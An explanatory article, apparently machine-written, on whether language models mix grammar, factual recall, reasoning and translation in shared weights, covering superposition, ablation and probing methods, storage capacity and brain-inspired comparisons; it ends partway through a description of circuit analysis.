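# Why large language models mix language, reasoning, knowledge and translation in one set of weights, and why separating them matters

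## What abilities does a language model combine, and what would separating them mean?

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text, at first only to predict what comes next. Training produces a long list of numbers, called weights, which normally stay fixed afterwards and which the program applies to every input. People use the same weights to summarise a contract, name the capital of a country, check an argument and turn German into English. Nobody assigns some weights to grammar and others to geography. Training might still separate these abilities into parts that engineers could inspect, change or remove one at a time, or it might leave them mixed. Researchers have to find out which by experiment.

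### One question, five abilities

Current models easily answer questions such as "¿Está la capital de Kenia más al norte que la de Perú?" ("Is the capital of Kenya further north than that of Peru?"). The answer is yes, because Nairobi lies about 1.3° south of the equator and Lima about 12° south. Answering correctly still requires several kinds of work.

Interpretation means working out what a piece of language means, here a yes-or-no question about which of two places lies further north. The phrase "la de Perú" ("the one of Peru") leaves out its noun. Supplying "capital" is gap-filling, which means adding something the text does not state. Spanish grammar nearly forces this choice, because the article is feminine and singular and "capital" is the obvious noun that fits. If the question were "is it far to the airport?", with no city named, the model would have to guess the city. Factual recall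 supplies the cities and their latitudes from the weights, since the question does not include them. Reasoning derives something new from the available information. Both cities lie south of the equator, so the one with the smaller latitude is further north, and anyone who forgets this will answer "No" even with both latitudes correct. Translation carries content from one language to another. The answer should be "Sí" even if the model learned Nairobi's latitude from English text.

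A correct "Sí" does not prove that every step went well. A model that took "la de Perú" to mean Peru itself would give the same answer, since most of Peru lies well south of Nairobi. A wrong "No" doesn't show which step failed, either. To examine the steps separately, *FAC2E* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) prompts models to write out what knowledge a question concerns, then how it applies, then the answer, and scores each step. Many of the models had trouble applying relevant knowledge. But the scores measure only what a model writes about its steps, which may not match the computation that produced the answer.

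*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) divides the abilities differently. It separates formal linguistic competence, which is getting the form of a language right, from functional competence, which is using language in the world. Most of the abilities needed to answer the Kenya question fall under functional competence.

Among the five abilities, the boundary between recall and reasoning is the least firm. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, distinguish the two by how much the information is transformed along the way. They define retrieval as identifying or recalling information with little or no change, and reasoning as composing or transforming it through steps such as inference, calculation or comparison. They treat the two as ends of a continuum, because most tasks need both. Where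 the Kenya question falls on that continuum depends on what the model learned. If the training text contained the sentence "Nairobi lies north of Lima", recall would be enough. A model that had learned only that Kenya straddles the equator and Peru lies south of it would need a short inference, and one that had learned both cities' exact latitudes would need to compare two signed numbers.

### The parts of a transformer

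Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, as Mahowald and colleagues describe it, the model predicts a token from the ones before it. The training program then compares the prediction with the actual token and sends the error back through the network to adjust the weights.

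Each token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. The open model Gaperon, which *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, has 32 layers and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text; *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares them to routers. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers transform the hidden state at each position separately. They also often retrieve facts, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of neural networks.

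Neither kind of component overwrites the hidden state. Each adds its output to what is already there:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

The MLP layer works on the sum after attention has added its part. By the last layer, the hidden state is the token's starting list of numbers plus everything the components have added. A final matrix converts the hidden state at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program uses these scores to pick the next token, appends it to the text and runs again.

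One plausible but unmeasured route for the Kenya question starts at the token "Perú", where an attention head brings in "capital" from earlier in the sentence and an MLP layer adds information about Lima. Later heads would carry this to the end of the question, the only position with access to all of it, and the comparison would happen there. Whatever the real route is, all of the work passes through the same few thousand numbers per token.

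### Three claims under one word

Abilities are entangled when nobody can change, remove or inspect one without affecting another. People who call a model entangled usually have in mind one of at least three more specific claims, none of which implies the others: that the abilities use the same weights, that they use overlapping directions in the hidden state, or that they improve and decline together in the model's behaviour.

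A direction is a pattern across the numbers of the hidden state, and researchers call it a feature when it represents something recognisable. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, with the content of one ability written as (1, 1) and that of another as (1, −1). These directions are at right angles, so a component that reads one picks up nothing of the other. Now suppose a layer multiplies each number by its own weight, so that both abilities pass through both weights. If the first weight is set to zero and the second is left at one, the patterns become (0, 1) and (0, −1), which lie on a single line. Editing one weight has damaged both abilities, even though their directions did not overlap.

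Overlap also occurs without shared weights. Some models have several MLPs in each layer, called experts, and a router that chooses among them for each token. The experts have separate weights, but, as *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out, they all read from and write into the same hidden state. Two experts can therefore write in nearly the same direction. Some overlap is unavoidable when a model stores more features than the hidden state has dimensions (superposition), but it may not affect test scores if the overlapping features are rarely active on the same token.

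Behaviour is the easiest of the three to measure, and models that are strong in one ability are mostly strong in others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyses scores from 156 models on ten benchmarks and finds that a single statistical factor accounts for 75% of the variance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) predicts most benchmark scores well from one capability number per model, with exceptions such as models that are strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also reports positive correlations throughout, but the correlation between a code-writing test and a hard test of general knowledge is only 0.04. That figure is weak evidence, because some of the paper's correlations may rest on as few as five models.

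Such correlations are weak evidence of how any one model is organized internally. If a company combined two unconnected networks, one for facts and one for arithmetic, and sold the pair in small, medium and large sizes, their scores would rise and fall together almost perfectly. Size may also help explain the correlations in the real data. An earlier analysis by Burnell and colleagues, reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), found three separable factors rather than one, and the factor for comprehension correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's number of weights.

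Scores for two abilities can also diverge when the abilities share the same weights. In their comparison of recall and reasoning, Wang and colleagues ran 16 models with and without an instruction to reason step by step, keeping each model's weights the same. Reasoning scores rose in 14 of the models and knowledge scores in nine, but only the rise in reasoning was statistically significant.

These claims matter for different kinds of work. Shared weights are a problem for anyone who edits weights, and overlapping directions are a problem for anyone who reads or adjusts the hidden state. Correlated scores are mainly a problem for people who design tests.

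### What would count as separation

Separating a model's abilities means arranging the model so that one ability can be changed, removed or inspected on its own. The simplest evidence of separation is selective damage, where removing one part of the model makes one ability collapse while another survives. This evidence is weak on its own, because the ability that collapsed may just be more fragile, and damage anywhere might have affected it first. A double dissociation answers that objection by adding a second part whose removal makes the other ability collapse while the first survives. The scores in this table are invented.

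| Invented scores, % correct | Recalling a latitude | Comparing two latitudes given in the question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intact model | 95 | 95 |
| Part A removed | 20 | 93 |
| Part B removed | 92 | 25 |
| Light damage everywhere | 60 | 85 |
| Heavy damage everywhere | 40 | 15 |

Parts A and B form a double dissociation. The two rows of general damage only resemble one, because a single resource that the tasks draw on in different ways would explain them. Comparison holds up better than recall under light damage and worse under heavy damage, so an observer who saw only those two models might infer two separate systems. But the lightly damaged model does better on both tasks. Bullinaria discusses this pattern as a resource artefact in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*. The results for parts A and B are not this kind of artefact, since removing A does more harm than removing B on one task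 and less harm on the other.

The method comes from neuropsychology, where researchers infer the organisation of the brain from patients with opposite deficits, and its value there is in dispute. In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan show that a single integrated network can produce opposite deficits. They trained a small network to form both regular English past tenses ("liked") and exceptions. Intact, it scored 100% on each. With 80% of its connections missing from the start of training, it scored 75% on regular verbs and 22% on exceptions. When they instead kept the connections but hid the regular ending from the network 60% of the time, as if a child could not hear it, it scored 38% on regular verbs and 97% on exceptions. They also cite a network by Plaut in which damage to one set of connections mainly hurt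 performance on abstract words and damage to another set mainly hurt performance on concrete ones, although both sets served both kinds of word.

Bullinaria is more sceptical, because in simulations with Chater, fully distributed networks showed only single dissociations once the two had avoided artefacts of very small networks. On this reading, the disagreement with Plaut is mostly about terminology. Yet Bullinaria's chapter also describes a strong double dissociation, between frequent irregular items and rare regular ones, after damage spread across a whole network, so part of the disagreement is over which confounds to control for. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* attributes apparent double dissociations in a single-mechanism network to chance. If a network is damaged often enough, some runs will fall in the tails of a bell curve and hurt one task more than the other. Anyone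 who searches hundreds of attention heads for a selective lesion runs the same risk, and should test the lesion again on new questions.

Damage to largely the same parts of a language model can even produce opposite failures. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) compares sets of attention heads whose removal imitates the human language disorders Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia. Across 13 pairs of these sets, the two shared 517 heads, compared with 165 expected by chance. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) accordingly treats a lesion as a test of how the model behaves when damaged, not as evidence of what the damaged part normally does.

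This dispute matters less to an engineer who wants to alter a model than to a neuropsychologist, who wants to infer a hidden design from damage. The engineer may just want to remove particular knowledge or a particular ability. If removing part A reliably erases the model's knowledge of latitudes but leaves its ability to make comparisons intact, that separation is useful whether or not part A counts as a module.

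Two criteria are stricter than selective harm. The first is sufficiency, meaning that a part can perform the ability by itself. Researchers look for a circuit, a small subset of components and connections, and replace the values outside it with values from an input that lacks the relevant information. If the behaviour survives, the circuit is sufficient. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour. The second criterion is independent replacement. Suppose Kenya moved its capital to a city north of the equator. If recall were properly separated, an engineer could swap in the new fact and the model would correctly answer every question that depends on it, still in Spanish and with the comparison intact.

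### Four methods and their limits

Ablation means removing or neutralising part of a model, usually by overwriting its output with zero, an average or a value from another input, and measuring what stops working. A drop in performance shows that the model needed the part under those conditions. The part may also have been in use if performance holds steady, because other components may take over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests for this by removing the main heads first and then looking for heads whose removal now matters. It reports that in GPT-2 Small, an early and much-studied language model, this method recovers the known backup heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) disputes that other components take over. It argues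 that the apparent backups are counterweights, which respond to the main signal all along, and finds that seven of the ten testable heads in the same circuit behave this way. On either account, the drop after an ablation can understate what the removed part contributed.

Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of the model into another and checks whether the output changes to match. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". After both have been run, the Colosseum prompt is run again with the value at one layer and position replaced by the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that value was enough to cause the shift in that context. With the Kenya question, one could patch in the hidden state from "Chile", whose capital lies far south of Lima, and see whether "Sí" turns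 into "No". A success doesn't prove that the model normally works that way. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites earlier findings that patching can change behaviour by activating a dormant pathway, and that the layer where such methods locate a fact does not predict which layer is best to edit.

Probing trains a small separate model to predict some property from a network's hidden state. A successful probe shows that the information can be extracted, but not that the network uses it. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) tested for the kind of information the Kenya question needs, using linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of nearly 40,000 places from the hidden states of Llama-2 models. In the largest model, the probe explained 91% of the variance on places it had not seen. Gurnee and Tegmark noted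 that the hidden state might encode only which country a place is in, and that the probe could have learned the map from its own training labels. To test this, they withheld whole countries from the probe's training. Its error, measured as the share of other places that it put nearer to a place's true location than the place itself, rose from about 0.07 to 0.16, still far better than the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The probe tended to get the withheld countries' relative position right but their absolute position wrong, which Gurnee and Tegmark count as weak evidence for a real map.

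The logit lens applies the model's final matrix to the hidden state at a middle layer to see which tokens that state would make most likely. It might show "Lima" at a middle layer before the model answers "Sí", but it cannot prove that later layers use "Lima". Barez and colleagues also stress that the final matrix fits the format of the last layer, and earlier layers may organise the same information quite differently, so a city could be represented in a middle layer without appearing in the lens.

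## Why does training mix these abilities in the same weights?

Training text carries no labels for which words state a fact, which follow from grammar and which complete an inference. The training program scores a model only on the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of T tokens, the loss is

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | tokens before t)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. A token contributes 0.11 to the total if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if the model gave it 0.5. Suppose the text is "Lima lies 12° south and Nairobi 1° south, so the city further north is Nairobi". Predicting the last word takes some grammar, since a name has to follow, and a comparison of two numbers. If the model puts most of its probability on "Lima", the loss is the same whether it misread the sentence or got the comparison backwards.

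The program then computes the gradient, which says for every weight how fast the loss would change if that weight changed, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Almost any weight that affected the prediction moves, including weights that had mostly served some other purpose. The effect on other texts depends on a product. After a step on text A, the loss on text B changes by approximately

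−(step size) × (gradient on A · gradient on B)

where the dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. If the two texts relied on separate weights, every term would be zero, and learning from one would leave the other alone. A positive total means that A helps with B, and a negative total means that A does damage. The loss has no term that pushes these products towards zero. If a lesson in Kenyan geography also shifts how the model handles Spanish, that costs nothing unless some prediction gets worse.

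### Three features in two dimensions

Overlap in the hidden state has a further cause, which is lack of room. Suppose a hidden state has two dimensions and the model needs three features: "the text is in Spanish", "the city is Lima" and "the question asks for a comparison". The furthest apart it can place three directions of length 1 is at 120 degrees:

Spanish = (1, 0), Lima = (−0.5, 0.87), comparison = (−0.5, −0.87)

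To read a feature, a later component multiplies the hidden state by that feature's direction, number by number, and adds the results.

| Active features | Reading for Spanish | Reading for Lima | Reading for comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Spanish and Lima | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lima, after deleting the Spanish direction | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |

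When one feature is active, each of the other two reads −0.5. A component that replaces negative numbers with zero (a ReLU) removes this interference, so three features fit into two dimensions without error as long as only one is active at a time. The Kenya question would activate all three. If all three are active at equal strength, the hidden state is the same as if none were, and no later component can recover them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use this arrangement in their survey of the theory, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, to show that whether features can share dimensions successfully depends on which ones occur together.

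The last row shows the result of trying to delete one feature. Removing everything along the Spanish direction also removes part of "Lima" and "comparison", because both lie partly along it. Each keeps 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 of its strength. They also become exact opposites, so in a question that needs both, they cancel out and leave no signal for either.

Packing features like this reduces errors when they are rarely active. In a simpler case from the same survey, two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, and each is active with probability p, independently of the other. Giving the dimension to one feature and dropping the other causes an error with probability p. Sharing causes errors only when both features are active, which has probability p², and then both readings are wrong. If each feature is active on one token in a hundred, dropping one causes an average of 0.01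 errors per token, while sharing causes 0.0002.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the effect by training small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually active, the networks kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks kept four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, they kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear" how much of this would carry over to real networks.

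In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Among toy networks of the same width, those that packed in more features reached a lower loss. The paper also examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion weights, treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature and taking its direction from the model's final matrix. These models had far more tokens than dimensions, and the mean squared overlap between token directions fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the width of the hidden state. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell at nearly the same rate, as it did in a toy model with strong superposition.

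Directions chosen at random also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, so the match in overlaps is weaker evidence than it appears. The study is also about how models pack their vocabulary, and they may pack facts or inference steps differently. Shi, Li and colleagues accept the empirical link between superposition and loss but consider its mechanism unproven.

Width makes a large difference to what packing costs. A formula that Liu and colleagues use gives the smallest possible value for the largest overlap between n directions in m dimensions:

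√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

If three directions share two dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by 0.5 or more, measured as the absolute cosine of the angle between them. For 50,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, that lower bound is only about 0.015, and deleting one of two directions that overlap by 0.015 would leave the other with 99.98% of its strength. Superposition alone therefore does not make two abilities inseparable in a wide model. An edit would do serious damage only if it removed many directions, or if the features were much closer together than they have to be.

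### Shared procedures and stored facts

Superposition concerns the hidden state, but training also favors reusing the weights themselves, because a mechanism reduces the average loss by its improvement per use multiplied by how often it is useful. For example, if a mechanism for comparing two numbers lowers the loss by 0.5 on one prediction in 10,000, whether the numbers are latitudes, prices or ages, it lowers the average loss by 0.00005. A mechanism that compared only latitudes, and gave the same improvement on one prediction in ten million, would lower the average by a thousandth as much. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any procedure that many texts need.

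Facts are different because a model usually can't derive one from another. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much room facts take by training models on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work. Models of a wide range of sizes and shapes could store about two bits per weight after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and one bit after seeing it 100 times. At two bits per weight, a model with seven billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

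*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which reuses the test, calculates that one biography contains about 47.6 bits of information without the name, which takes roughly 24 weights to store. Around 16 of those bits are for the birth date, which the experimenters drew at random. The city of work adds no bits because it is always the city where the employer has its headquarters. A model that learns the headquarters of 263 employers can work out the city of work for millions of people from their employers.

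Twenty-four weights per person is an average, and the facts about one person need not be stored in any particular 24 weights. Models without any MLP layers still stored nearly two bits of knowledge per weight, although ordinary models often retrieve facts in their MLP layers. Reducing each weight to eight bits of precision did not reduce the amount of knowledge stored. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the knowledge must be stored compactly across all the layers, which would put it in the same weights that do the model's other work.

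Other training text can reduce a model's capacity for useful facts. When seven out of every eight training tokens were junk, that capacity fell 20-fold if the model saw each useful fact 100 times, but only 1.3-fold if it saw each one 1,000 times. Putting a special marker at the start of each useful passage, much as a web address identifies Wikipedia, reduced the 20-fold drop to twofold. How a model divides its weights between facts and everything else therefore depends partly on how the training text is labelled, even when the loss function is the same.

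Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per weight. They trained models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so they measured raw storage rather than facts a model can use to answer questions. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two results as a range of two to four bits. It also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data. This estimate is much less optimistic than Allen-Zhu and Li's, which is a reason not to apply rates from invented biographies directly to real-world facts.

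By any of these figures, a model can store only a small fraction of what it reads. Morris and colleagues mention a model with eight billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store about one bit for every 500 tokens. In their experiments on real text, models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. When the training data exceeded that capacity, they memorised less and relied more on patterns that held across passages.

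### Tracing answers back to training documents

If facts need storage of their own and procedures are reusable, the two should depend on different training documents. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using two models with 7 and 35 billion weights. For each model, they took 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, and ranked five million training documents by their influence on each answer. Removing a document and retraining would measure its influence exactly, but doing that millions of times would take too much computation. They instead estimated how the probability of the answer would change if the document counted for slightly more in training.

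For the smaller model, the answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time, compared with 7.4% for the mathematical questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Ruis and colleagues did find documents in the sample containing answers to individual steps for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, but those documents ranked lower. The highly ranked documents often demonstrated the method. Formulas or computer code for calculating the slope of a line appeared in the top 100 for 16 of 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even when the numbers differed, while most factual questions depended on their own documents.

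The five million documents were only a sample of the training data, so documents that mattered more may have been left out. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the result, partly because control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning mostly did not show the shared pattern. However, the mathematics was simple, and the method counted only the weights in MLP layers.

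*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, 2024) searched the training data of the Pythia models for documents that contained matching phrases from a question and its answer, then checked whether the models gave higher probabilities to pairs that occurred together more often. On trivia questions the models did, with correlations above 0.35 in some cases, and the effect grew with model size. For translation and school mathematics, the correlation was not significant. Larger models also produced more translation pairs that appeared in no training document. The mathematics result is weak evidence, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems. As a check, the paper multiplied gradients, as in the formula at the start of this section, and again found that related documents had the most influence on trivia and the least on translation.

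Neither study shows that facts and procedures end up in different weights. Training on a geography page and training on a lesson about slopes can teach a model different things by adjusting the same weights, and a measure of influence that adds up effects over all the weights cannot show which weights produced them.

Later research has examined which kinds of text help each other. In the rankings by Ruis and colleagues, code was heavily overrepresented among both the documents that helped with mathematics and those that hurt. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) traces influence in fine-tuning, a later stage of training on selected examples. It finds that mathematical problems improve coding and coding problems improve mathematics, with hard mathematics and easy code helping most. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) argues that the benefit comes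 from structured reasoning, which code often contains, rather than from code itself. It also cites a finding by Aryabumi and colleagues that training on a corpus of more than three-quarters code severely harms performance on knowledge tasks. Part of that harm may come from having fewer pages that state facts.

### Pressures towards separate mechanisms

Training can also pull in the other direction. One way to encourage this is to charge the network for its connections, by adding a penalty to the loss:

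total loss = prediction loss + λ × Σ |w|

Here w stands for each weight and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This L1 penalty pushes every weight towards zero with the same force, whatever its size, so connections that contribute little disappear. An L2 penalty adds up the squared weights instead, so its force fades as a weight shrinks and many small weights remain.

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained a small network on five calculations, such as a + b, a² and a(a + b), without assigning any part of the network to a particular calculation. They gave each important weight a higher score the more it served a single calculation. Without a penalty on the weights, the deepest block between the hidden layers scored 0.28. With a fairly strong L1 penalty it scored 0.88, and a small set of weights could then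 carry out one calculation nearly as well as the full network while doing worse on the others. The first block stayed largely shared across calculations. An L2 penalty of the same strength produced much less specialisation.

That experiment favoured separation more than language modelling does. Each of the five calculations had its own section of the output, so the last layers could route each result separately. A language model expresses facts, inferences and translations through scores for the same vocabulary.

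The result for L2 matters because developers commonly keep training stable with weight decay, which works in much the same way. Weight decay shrinks all weights a little at each step. In Liu and colleagues' toy model, strong weight decay reduced superposition, but by leaving out rarer features. With an equivalent effect, a language model would store fewer facts. There is some evidence that weight decay can also help separate what remains. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) found that more weight decay usually sharpened the difference between memorised and general directions in the weights of image models.

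Sparse activation, in which only part of a network works on each input, limits how many weights a given error can adjust. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) sends each input to a few groups of neurons that compete for it. The groups specialise, and accuracy stays close to that of an ordinary network. But they specialise in classes of input, so in a language model one group might handle geography and another law, each with its own mixture of recall and reasoning.

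A third pressure comes from tasks that reuse the same parts in new combinations. Kashtan and Alon, cited in Shi, Ouyang and Qian, found that networks evolved under changing goals became modular when the goals shared sub-problems. Language tasks also share many sub-problems, and a single mechanism for comparing both latitudes and prices would be easier to replace than a separate mechanism for each.

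Whether such a mechanism stays distinct may depend on how much it communicates with the rest of the network. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna, 2021) reports that two sub-networks that had to exchange information to solve a task specialised only when very few connections joined them. Even a moderate number left them entangled. The components of an ordinary transformer all share one hidden state, so communication between them is far less restricted.

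### Accident of the objective or efficient solution?

On one view, the mixture is an accident, because the loss depends only on a model's outputs and training stops at whatever arrangement of weights happens to produce them. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, an experiment in which people bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The other learned the finished picture by gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train language models. The bred network uses a single mechanism for symmetry to draw both halves of the face, while the trained network draws each half separately. Changing weights can vary the skull in recognisable ways in the bred network, but mostly does not in the trained one.

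Kumar and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the order in which things are learned. Picbreeder's users found symmetry long before they found a skull, so everything they found later built on symmetry. A language model is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, and may develop makeshift arithmetic for calculus before it has a general method to reuse. When Woolley and Stanley gave Picbreeder's own evolutionary method a finished image as its target, the resulting networks were more bloated than the originals, so gradient descent may not be the main cause.

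The evidence from language models is more indirect. Kumar and colleagues cite research showing that Claude added 36 and 59 partly by using a rough rule for the sum of a number near 40 and a number near 50. In their own trials, with three attempts at each task, GPT-4o (a version from early 2025) correctly replaced the first, third, fifth and seventh items in a list of numbers but not in a sentence. This suggests that it used two procedures where one would do. They also describe an error in counting mixed objects that GPT-3 made and GPT-4 did not, and say it is unclear whether the later model had merged its procedures or had just learned more cases.

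The rival view is that networks mix abilities because this uses limited room efficiently. Rare features seldom occur together, so they can share the same room with little interference. Liu and colleagues' toy networks also support this view, since stronger superposition lowered their loss. Kumar and colleagues suggest that superposition may itself result from disorganised circuitry. That seems wrong as a general explanation, because the networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* packed features together even though their only task was to store and recover them and they had no duplicated procedures.

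Keeping two procedures for the same job wastes weights that could hold facts, but saving weights doesn't explain all mixing, because some occurs where there is no shortage of room. Shi, Li and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues in which single neurons came to respond to several features even though each feature could have had its own dimension. The random starting weights happened to favour the same neuron for more than one feature, and training kept the arrangement. A mixed neuron is therefore not enough to infer a lack of space. It also doesn't prove that the features' directions overlap.

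The two views therefore apply to different parts of the mixture. Overlap between rare features looks largely efficient, while duplicated or needlessly tangled procedures seem to come more from the path training took. A wider model would have room to reduce the overlap. Width alone would not merge two versions of arithmetic, but more varied data might. Kumar and colleagues propose training one network on two skulls, then four, eight and more, to see whether it eventually learns symmetry once for all of them or keeps learning each half separately.

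## Does a model handle grammar apart from thinking?

Grammar helps a model predict almost every word, so training strongly favors developing mechanisms for it. These mechanisms may or may not be separate from the ones used for reasoning and recalling facts. Researchers usually frame the question using Mahowald and colleagues' distinction between formal and functional competence.

Formal competence is knowing which sounds can make up a word, how words take endings, how they combine into sentences and which words fit which slots. A person who has it writes "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", matching "are" to "dogs" even though "bedroom" is closer. Functional competence covers logic and mathematics, knowledge of the world, keeping track of the situation a text describes, and working out what other people think and want.

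### The evidence from the brain

Mahowald and colleagues base the distinction on the human brain. The language network, a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left, responds reliably when people hear, read or produce sentences. Brain scans show no such response there when people do arithmetic, follow a logical argument, read computer code or think about someone else's state of mind. Studies of brain damage also support the distinction, since some people with global aphasia can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and reason about cause and effect despite having lost nearly all ability to speak or understand language.

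On this basis, Mahowald and colleagues suggest that a model may need mechanisms specialised for formal competence to use language as people do. Engineers could build these mechanisms in, as in models with brain-inspired modules, or the mechanisms could emerge on their own during training.

Their paper also judged the models of early 2024 to be near human level in English form but "patchy" in function. The judgment about function is now out of date. The strongest models of 2026 prove hard theorems, and even ordinary open models now do about as well on simple reasoning tests as on language tests. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. A model had to get both right, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-2 Small scored 77% on language but only 3% on formal reasoning,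 5% on physical reasoning and 9% on social reasoning, mostly because it chose the same answer for both versions. Six open models with 24 to 123 billion weights averaged between 77% and 85% in every area.

Leivada, Dentella and Murphy (2023) criticize this distinction in *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models*. They argue that aphasia in adults doesn't show that language and thought develop separately, that syntax limits which thoughts people can express, and that putting a concept into a word can change the concept. This is a serious objection to a theory of how children learn. It matters less for language models, where the practical question is whether a trained model's abilities can be separated, however it acquired them.

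Leivada and colleagues also point out that meaning makes the boundary between the two competences unclear. Mahowald and colleagues count word meaning as formal and general knowledge as functional, but knowing that a rose is a flower could be either. Other critics doubt the brain evidence. According to Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Murphy and Woolnough think it relies too heavily on one kind of brain scan, while Forkel and Hagoort question whether formal and functional language use can be separated at all. In support of the distinction, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, conclude that formal aspects of language are better than functional ones at modelling the human language network.

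Another objection, that models have not mastered even form, has become less convincing. Leivada and colleagues relied on exchanges from early 2023 in which ChatGPT missed agreement errors and took eating "breakfast with dirty socks" to mean eating the socks. But ChatGPT had to judge sentences and explain its judgments, which takes more than formal competence. Hanna and colleagues tested only whether models assigned a higher probability to the correct verb form, and their five models did so 92 to 98% of the time.

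### How to find a circuit

Hanna and colleagues tested for the division inside base models, which have had no training beyond text prediction. They used one model from each of five families, with 2 to 8 billion weights, and ten main tasks. The five formal tasks were:

- making a verb agree with its subject ("The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are")
- choosing "she" or "he" to match an earlier noun
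- choosing between "never" and "ever", which needs a negative word before it
- naming a category ("Roses are a type of" flower)
- giving the plural or singular of an invented noun such as "trult"

The five functional tasks were:

- working out who received an object
- remembering which box holds which object
- remembering an object's colour
- picking a year later than a given one
- naming a country's capital

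For each task, they looked for a circuit in the model, which they treated as a network whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers. Each component adds its output to the hidden state, so it connects to every later component. To find out which connections matter, they paired each input with a corrupted version that has a different correct answer, such as "The key on the cabinet". They measured how strongly the model favored the right answer, here as the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs.

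The direct method would be to corrupt one connection at a time and measure the change in the score, but this takes a separate run for each connection. Edge attribution estimates all the changes from a few runs:

estimated effect = (sender's corrupted output − sender's clean output) · (gradient of the score at the receiver's input)

If the corruption moves a head's output by 2 in some direction, and the score falls by 0.1 for each unit moved in that direction at the receiver, the estimated effect of the connection is −0.2. This assumes the score changes linearly. Because it often doesn't, Hanna and colleagues took the gradient at several points between the clean and corrupted inputs.

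They then ranked the connections by the size of their effect, ignoring the sign, and kept as few of the top ones as they could while the circuit still did the task. To test a circuit, they ran the model on the clean input but gave every connection outside the circuit its corrupted value. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that survives:

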